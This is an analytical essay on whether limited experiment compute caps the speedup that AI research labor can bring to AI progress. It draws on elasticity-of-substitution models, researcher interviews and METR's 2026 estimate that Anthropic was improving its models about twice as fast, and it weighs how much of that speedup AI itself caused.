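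When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. If compute stays fixed, C is 1, and the sum in the brackets can never fall below 1 − a. This puts a ceiling on the software speedup:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With equal weights on labor and compute, the ceiling on overall speedup is 2 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 4 at about 0.67. The ceiling of 2 corresponds to a project that spends half its time on people's work and half on running experiments. If AI does the people's work instantly, the project takes half as long. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that Amdahl's law has the same form.

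The table shows software speedups with equal weights and fixed experiment compute. The last column adds Greenblatt's assumption that software accounts for two thirds of normal AI progress.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor speedup of 2 | Labor speedup of 10 | Labor speedup of 100 | Ceiling | Labor speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | impossible |
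| 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 6.3 |

At a labor speedup of 2, the elasticity makes almost no difference. Labor speedups in 2026 were probably around this size, so the pace of progress so far is very weak evidence about where a ceiling might be.

Whether faster research labor alone could bring a company to these thresholds depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, even unlimited labor would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast, which is short of Anthropic's doubling. At 0.67, overall progress could become up to 3 times as fast, which is past Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. At 0.83, research labor would have to become about 180 times as fast to reach the Critical level.

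The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the three ceilings fall to 1.5, 2.25 and 7.6. A company could raise them by spending its labor savings on more chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, moving the whole research budget to chips would raise the ceiling from 1.5 to 2.25. Doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling, and companies such as Anthropic keep adding compute, though some of that growth only sustains the usual pace of progress.

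Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Labor then has a weight of zero, so even an infinite labor speedup would not make algorithms improve faster. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.

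The paper assumes a strict compute limit because this is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and it states that the model only works if compute is the main constraint. The forecast therefore shows what would follow from such a limit but is not evidence that there is one.

### Why compute might be the limit

The case for a compute limit has four premises:

1. Researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work.
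2. Many tests are only informative if they use a lot of compute.
3. A large test takes time to run, however quickly someone prepares it.
4. A company can expand AI labor much faster than its supply of chips.

If all four are true, a company with abundant AI labor would first get as much as it could out of every experiment, and after that more labor would not help. Progress might even slow down, because finding each new improvement tends to take more experiments than the last.

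OpenAI's use of compute is evidence that AI research depends on testing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. But some improvements need little compute. One of the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by chips.

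Another interviewee gave an example of why model size matters in experiments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers who tested it only on GPT-2 might have abandoned an important method. Still, companies already run many small experiments, which are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, and AI can greatly reduce that time.

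Large runs are harder to speed up. One interviewee said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not make an enormous difference.

AI labor can grow faster than the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was probably very low at the start.

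### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies responded to falling compute prices. If a company uses far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes. If it barely changes the mix, it probably needs both. For a company that minimizes its costs, the relationship is

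log(research compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, was 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes.

The result reversed when they counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which need more compute as models grow. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

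The same behavior can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and the largest training runs become 100 times bigger. A company responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee.

- Measured in raw compute, the company bought 100 times as much of something that had become 10 times cheaper. This implies an elasticity of 2.
- Measured in frontier-sized experiments, the price rose tenfold, because each one needs 100 times the compute. The company still runs as many per employee as before, which implies an elasticity of 0.

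With equal weights on labor and compute, a labor speedup of 10 would make software progress 4.6 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but would not speed it up if the elasticity is 0.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. This favors the frontier version, but its data are weaker. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments was therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

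The one-third figure is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the same company used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training that year, though the two estimates may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Spending can also be used to estimate the weight on labor. If a company divides its budget well, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in the Cobb-Douglas function. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending, which leaves one third for labor. If Greenblatt's formula used one third instead of 0.55, doubling overall progress would take a labor speedup of about 16 instead of 5.3.

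But this probably understates how useful faster researchers would be. A company can hire more people, but it can't pay its staff to think twice as fast, and extra people are worth less than faster ones. If we correct for this with the usual parallelization exponent of 0.7, the same spending suggests a weight of about 0.42 on serial labor. Doubling overall progress would then take a labor speedup of about 9.

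### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine every employee at their company being replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The copies had their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers then estimated how long it would take to make several years' worth of normal progress.

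| Researcher | Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years | 1.5 |
| | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 30 years in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months | 10 |
| | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 |
| | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarizes the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. Having 30 times as many workers is equivalent to working about 11 times as fast, so the scenario amounts to a labor speedup of roughly 320 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would make overall progress about 16 times as fast, although he does not trust the formula for such large increases. Only one researcher gave a number higher than 16.

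Three of the five expected 5 or 10 years of progress to arrive just 2 to 3.3 times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this would mean an exponent of 0.16 to 0.26, close to what Anthropic's April figures imply. That range of speedups would also fit a CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.67, which gives an overall speedup of 2.7.

The researchers' answers may look more pessimistic about labor than they are, because they partly reflect how research gets harder over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to come 10 times as fast, but ten years of progress to come only about 3 times as fast. The sample is also tiny, and Forethought found the participants through its professional networks. They answered before the first reasoning models came out, so they had little experience of AI that could do much research work.

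Two models from 2026 leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute but notes that it could strongly complement research labor and so hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. In their model, AI progress accelerates without growth in other inputs if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%.

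They estimate the actual figure at about 9% by spreading the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's survey over 16 points of progress. But this estimate treats a fourfold gain in labor as a fourfold gain in research. With experiment compute fixed and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the figure would be about 5%. They also expect the return to better models to keep rising, so a low figure now doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration later.

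### Learning more from each experiment

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate from US factories, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is about 0.7. With equal weights, this implies a ceiling of about 5. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson disputes the comparison because studies of this kind usually observe only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to equipment, while AI could multiply research labor by many thousands.

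They also count workers without considering that AI workers could be smarter. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. An influx of workers might also be more useful once the company has reorganized around them, which fast AI workers could do in days or weeks.

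The most important difference from a factory is that AI researchers can run experiments with less compute. They can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a run early when it is clearly failing, or use one run to answer several questions. A factory can't replace most of its machines with miniature ones. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But he based this range largely on his judgment about the ceiling, so it isn't independent evidence for a high ceiling.

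Forethought's interviewees disagreed widely about how much these methods could speed up the experimental part of a project. The table shows their estimates.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

If the gains multiply, they total about 1.6 times for researcher 1 and at least 40 times for researcher 3. This may explain much of why researcher 1 expected a modest speedup and researcher 3 expected a speedup of 20 times. Researcher 1's view is closer to current practice for the largest runs, since companies already remove most bugs at small scale before starting a large run.

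Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Software progress would then increase the number of experiments a company can run as well as its research labor.

A skeptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. Davidson thinks that if this were true, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years, which it has not. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there is now room for fewer frontier-sized experiments. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but research labor grew a lot over the same period and may have made up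 for some of the lost experiments.

Small experiments sometimes mislead, because some ideas that improve small models don't help large ones, or even harm them. A company could avoid part of this problem by aiming for a smaller final model. In the discussion below *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant considers cutting the final training run to a thousandth of its planned size, so that the company could run many experiments close to that size. The cut would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which would be worth it if the extra experiments sped up research enough.

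### One slow researcher

Greenblatt objects to treating today's mix of labor and compute as the natural reference point. He imagines a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as good as a median employee at an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could apply the CES formula to his own situation and conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster. That would be absurd, since real AI companies, with ordinary human researchers, progress far more than a few times as fast as Bob could.

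The formula also limits how much more compute can speed up AI progress. People in a world with today's researchers and only an abacus could use it to conclude that modern chips would make progress just a few times faster. The compute available for experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become such a severe constraint that more compute was nearly useless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share grew.

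Davidson replies that today's mix is not arbitrary. AI companies pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs are clearly valuable. Bob would not ask for more chips, because he couldn't use the ones he has. He would know that labor was the constraint and would not assume equal weights.

Davidson accepts the historical argument against a strong limit on raw compute, and it moved him further toward a high elasticity. The argument is weaker against a limit on frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than raw compute, and a company has to spend more and more just to keep it constant. Davidson guesses that research labor, adjusted for quality and for the difficulty of coordinating more people, has grown about tenfold in a decade. Even at an elasticity of about 0.7, that growth would make experiments scarcer without making further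 labor useless.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* examines the reverse question of how much progress would slow down with worse labor. It compares three companies with the same total compute, equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip running for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
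| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for a year. SlowCorp, which has worse labor than NormalCorp, would presumably achieve far less, perhaps no more than NormalCorp does in a tenth of its year. If worse labor makes progress ten times slower, AutomatedCorp's better labor should make it at least about ten times faster. The post's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

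The AutomatedCorp thought experiment allows for the difficulty of coordinating so many workers, which puts the company's labor speedup at about 160, before counting its better staff. A 10- to 20-fold gain in software progress then implies a Cobb-Douglas exponent of roughly 0.45 to 0.6, a range that includes Greenblatt's 0.55. The result supports his conversion if the two steps are symmetric.

Slowing researchers down and speeding them up have symmetric effects only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1. In that case, with equal weights on the two inputs, making researchers ten times slower or faster would slow or speed up software progress by a factor of 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times slower researchers would make progress 5.5 times slower, but ten times faster researchers would make it only 1.8 times faster. Someone who thinks compute limits progress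 can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

The post compares this with growing wheat, where taking away most of the water ruins the harvest but adding a hundred times as much barely helps. According to the post, AI research is probably not so finely balanced, because compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either compute or labor becoming useless. In another of the post's examples, aliens who really are as slow as SlowCorp's staff could argue just as confidently that faster researchers would hardly help, and they would be wrong. People who think returns to labor run out just above the human level need to explain why humans are in a special position and the aliens are not.

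Commenters on the post pointed out that SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp would both start with unsuitable methods, but AutomatedCorp's staff would have 50 years to fix them. AI companies have built their methods around a very different mix of chips, researchers and time, so SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips per researcher, can't even finish a normal training run within a week. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models faster. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, which makes the tenfold starting point doubtful.

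The thought experiment is more useful for exposing an assumption than for estimating a speedup. The argument about the aliens makes a very low ceiling hard to defend without specific evidence about human researchers. But Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is at least an attempt to provide such evidence, and the intuition that SlowCorp would struggle can't refute it.

### A limit that applies only to compute

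Compute could also be a hard limit even if labor never was. In this asymmetric model, more compute would always speed up progress. More labor would multiply the rate of progress, but only up to a fixed cap that didn't depend on how much compute the company had. This could happen if researchers eventually designed experiments as well as possible and could learn more only by running bigger ones.

This model avoids the objection about Bob and the abacus, because it does not imply that compute growth should have stopped helping long ago. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible but finds it odd that additional labor would eventually become worthless if a company kept expanding labor and compute together. The model would also still need an explanation of why the cap is close to what human researchers already achieve.

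Davidson finds the consequence less strange. As training runs grow, experiments of a fixed size become less informative, and researchers might learn nothing from an experiment that uses a billionth of the compute of a frontier run. Experiment designs may also reach a point where nobody can improve them further. But he agrees that these limits are unlikely to matter before research is ten times as fast.

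A tenfold cap on the speedup in software progress would therefore do little to keep overall progress below the companies' thresholds. If software progress became ten times as fast and training compute kept growing at its usual pace, overall progress would be about seven times as fast, which exceeds both Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup.

### Experiments that must run one after another

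Progress could also hit a limit even if a company had plenty of chips, because some experiments cannot start until earlier ones produce results. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

Suppose a line of research needs ten experiments in a row. Each takes seven days, and the researchers need three days to interpret the results and prepare the next one. The sequence takes 100 days. If AI did the researchers' part instantly, the sequence would still take 70 days, so the research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of chips would help only if it shortened each run.

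The history of rapidly growing compute can't rule out this limit, since it concerns the number of rounds of experiments a company can fit into a year, not the amount of compute. There are several ways around it, however:

- A company can spread a run over more chips to finish sooner, although the chips then spend more time exchanging data.
- Researchers can use smaller experiments or stop them early.
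- They can start the next experiment for each likely result before the current one ends, which saves time but uses more compute.

If each experiment in the example took three days, instant researchers would finish in 30 days, more than three times as fast as before. The limit therefore depends on how short useful experiments can be.

Davidson expects sequential experiments to slow progress somewhat, but he thinks it could still become ten times as fast. A formula with a steep enough slowdown would imply that other sciences had reached a point where more research effort was pointless, which he says has never happened. But other sciences have never had a sudden hundredfold increase in labor, so their history is only weak evidence about how AI research would respond to one.

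### Measuring the limit directly

Experiments inside AI companies could replace much of this guesswork. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labor and compute, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. They also suggest an even cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

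The managers' answers could help estimate the weights on labor and compute, but they would provide almost no evidence about a ceiling. With equal weights, doubling labor makes software progress 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the labor, the corresponding speedups are 1.8 and 3.2. Experiments with AI agents could test increases of this size, because a company can run ten times as many agents far more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

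## Measured acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 and its causes

Anthropic's benchmark scores show how fast its models improved in a year when its staff came to rely heavily on AI. The scores measure progress directly, so they can be used to estimate a speedup without a survey or a guess about exponents. The cause of the speedup is much harder to identify, because Anthropic's staff, chips and AI tools were all growing at the same time.

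### How to read a speedup from the AECI

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the numbers that best match the scores the models actually got. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

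The number k measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a k of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should get half the questions right, a model at 150 should get 88%, and a model at 160 should get 98%. Going from 160 to 170 would add less than two percentage points. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, it shows little about how much better the newest ones are, so the index needs a supply of harder tests. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough.

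An analyst estimates a speedup by picking a date, fitting one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's October 2026 data was about 29 points a year. METR put this at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. That is close to Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the best models from all developers, so Anthropic's earlier rate looks ordinary.

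The date chosen as the breakpoint matters a lot when only a few models come after it. If errors in the scores change the measured gain by 3 points, the slope is off by about 10% over a year in which the index rises by 29 points, but by about 40% over three months in which it rises by about 7.

### The bend in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's scores began rising faster with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The new slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on the breakpoint. Although nearly all of that range is above 2, Anthropic said AI had sped up its overall pace of research by a factor "well short of" 2. METR (2026) quoted that statement in July.

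Anthropic investigated several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified, and in others it became unclear who deserved credit once Anthropic reconstructed the whole timeline. Anthropic admitted that it mainly followed up on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

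The timing also makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview caused its own high score. It could not have helped with research finished before it existed, so any AI help must have come from earlier, weaker models.

A larger model could explain the bend even if research had not sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic had also gained a huge cluster of chips in the second half of 2025. If it had used more training compute than its trend would suggest, progress might slow again with later models. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models do better on its internal benchmarks than on external ones, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

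In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 interpreted the same bend as a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) was always skeptical of this interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he considers it valid for the public models but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR could include, rule it out. Anthropic's own estimates were also rising by then. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about the end of September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and one for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7.

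### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement.

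*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. METR could therefore put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded instead of testing them itself.

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well these reflect broader real-world ability. METR called the judgment highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3x or 3x.

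The table shows the main estimates from METR, along with two that dprkay got by redrawing METR's graph.

| Analysis of the AECI | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate, with a break in October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 |
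| dprkay, the same but with the steeper slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its heavy redactions removed most of METR's most informative evidence. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible research bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could only list what it had seen, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

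Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions are therefore a reason to trust the public figure less, but only a weak reason to think the true figure is higher.

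METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR added that criticizing a company's redactions could affect whether METR gets such access again.

### How solid the doubling is

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes it quite likely that Anthropic's progress on this index sped up, but not that it doubled. The interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. Other reasonable analysis choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

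The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The earlier figures for Anthropic might be too low, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic was improving. METR's overall judgment of about 2 fits better with the second explanation.

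METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR used the average pace over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. If the index had risen by 18 points a year over three model generations within those nineteen months, a current rate of 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. But AI was already helping with some research in 2025. If METR could remove that help from the baseline, the earlier rate would be lower and the speedup higher.

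A jump may still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay finds it hard not to see one in the graph, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. Since the acceleration began, models outside the Mythos family have improved by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At these rates the two trend lines would soon cross, so at least one rate has to change. The smaller models may be catching up partly because Anthropic can train them on Mythos outputs.

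dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. This seems plausible, since a new model takes time to affect progress. Researchers have to learn how to use it, and improvements to pretraining don't show up until Anthropic has trained another model. A single straight line through the whole year would hide a gradual rise like this. With so few models and such large errors, however, the data cannot distinguish it from a single change of slope.

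Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, so the newest scores are the least reliable. METR had similar trouble with publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How much of it AI caused

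METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this estimate substantially uncertain and redacted its reasons at Anthropic's request. If progress is now twice as fast and the effects of the different causes multiply together, AI's 80% share is a factor of 2^0.8, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This share applies only to the acceleration in autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration, in late 2025. An estimate of AI's average share since October 2025, the period over which the 1.9 is averaged, would presumably be lower.

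Staff growth is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. But the old pace of progress already reflects hiring at the usual rate, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if it had sped up or if the new people were unusually good. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

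METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life", early indications that this might change soon. This finding is consistent with the 80% figure, because AI can speed up people's work a lot without doing the most important parts of it. It suggests that Anthropic was seeing the effects of faster human researchers, not yet of an automated research staff.

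METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic started building bigger models faster, but not every explanation based on computing power. Compute for experiments and for the other preparatory uses that Denain and Wu describe, such as generating training data, could have grown unusually fast while compute for final training runs kept to its old trend.

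### Whether experiment compute was a major cause

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that much of the acceleration came from increased R&D compute and concludes that AI itself caused less than half of it. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas ready to test, so additional experiment compute becomes more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong reason to buy more compute or move chips over from other uses.

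The calculation starts from Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on experiment compute:

1. AI makes research labor K times as productive. The value of one more chip for experiments then rises by a factor of K^0.55.
2. If extra chips always cost the same, the company keeps adding them until the value of another one is back down to its cost. This happens when experiment compute has also grown K-fold.
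3. Software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a scale where speedups multiply, labor accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%.
4. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli splits this 80% in the same proportions, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The other 20% stays unexplained.

The growth in compute has to be beyond what would have happened anyway. If K were 2, Anthropic would need twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it.

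Comments from Anthropic's staff fit the argument. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another credited AI with letting people try many more experiments at once, which is only possible with enough chips to run them.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false. Chips are scarce, and a company that takes them from serving customers loses revenue. If every 1% of additional experiment compute raises the cost of the next chip by c%, step 2 changes, because the company stops adding chips sooner. Labor's share of the combined effect then becomes

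labor's share = (0.55 + c) / (1 + c)

The table works this out for several costs. The last column multiplies the share by METR's 80%.

| Cost of the next chip when experiment compute doubles | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times as high | 62% | 50% |
| 1.4 times as high | 70% | 56% |
| Twice as high | 78% | 62% |
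| 2.5 times as high | about 80% | about 65% |

Tadepalli emphasizes the last row. AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% only if costs rise about 2.5 times with every doubling, which is very steep. But a cost increase of just 15% per doubling is enough to overturn the claim that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. A company that has to outbid others for chips, or turn customers away, could easily face an increase that large.

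Tadepalli's partial answer is that labor and compute may be harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes. In that case, faster researchers would need extra compute even more, and AI's share of the combined effect would stay below 75% even if costs rose fourfold with each doubling. The staff comments support this, though a few remarks about bottlenecks are not enough to estimate an elasticity.

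Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its compute. If it had made less than a third of the best possible adjustment in a year, AI's share of the combined effect would reach 80%. Tadepalli would be shocked by so small an adjustment, because allocating compute is one of the main things leading AI companies think about. By the same formula, AI's share of the whole acceleration would stay below half only if Anthropic had made almost three quarters of the adjustment, which is a much stronger assumption than that it had made some adjustment.

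A higher exponent on labor would also support METR's figure. Tadepalli considers a higher exponent implausible because AI companies' budgets suggest that it is, if anything, below 0.55, which would give compute a larger share.

METR may have counted compute differently. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effects of any experiment compute that became worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. This would be reasonable for estimating what would have happened without AI, since Anthropic would have had neither the faster researchers nor the same reason to buy extra chips. But estimating how much a limit on experiment compute would slow progress requires a separate figure for compute. Tadepalli's result makes such a limit look more useful, even if AI was the original cause of the whole acceleration.

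### What Anthropic has published about its compute

Anthropic's published figures do little to settle this dispute. For the week of July 13 to 20, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Tadepalli's argument is about growth over a year, which figures for a single week cannot show.

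The 12% is relevant to the worry that AI agents doing research take chips away from the experiments they are supposed to run. If the 12% is the compute used to run the agents, and all of it would otherwise have gone to experiments, experiment compute fell by 12%. By Greenblatt's formula, this would slow software progress by about 6%, which is small compared with the speedups in question. But the agents' compute use will grow if Anthropic runs many more of them.

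Total spending gives a rough idea of how much compute Tadepalli's explanation requires. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By Greenblatt's numbers, overall progress doubles when software progress is 2.5 times as fast, so under Tadepalli's explanation experiment compute would have to reach 2.5 times its trend. If the trend is fourfold growth per year, experiment compute would have to grow about tenfold in one year, or about eightfold if other causes explain a fifth of the acceleration.

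Growth that fast is possible, but people inside the company would find it hard to miss. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. That revenue could have paid for part of the growth, and Anthropic could also have moved chips from other work. But the total includes computing power for customers, and an average since 2023 does not show whether spending on research grew unusually fast in the last year.

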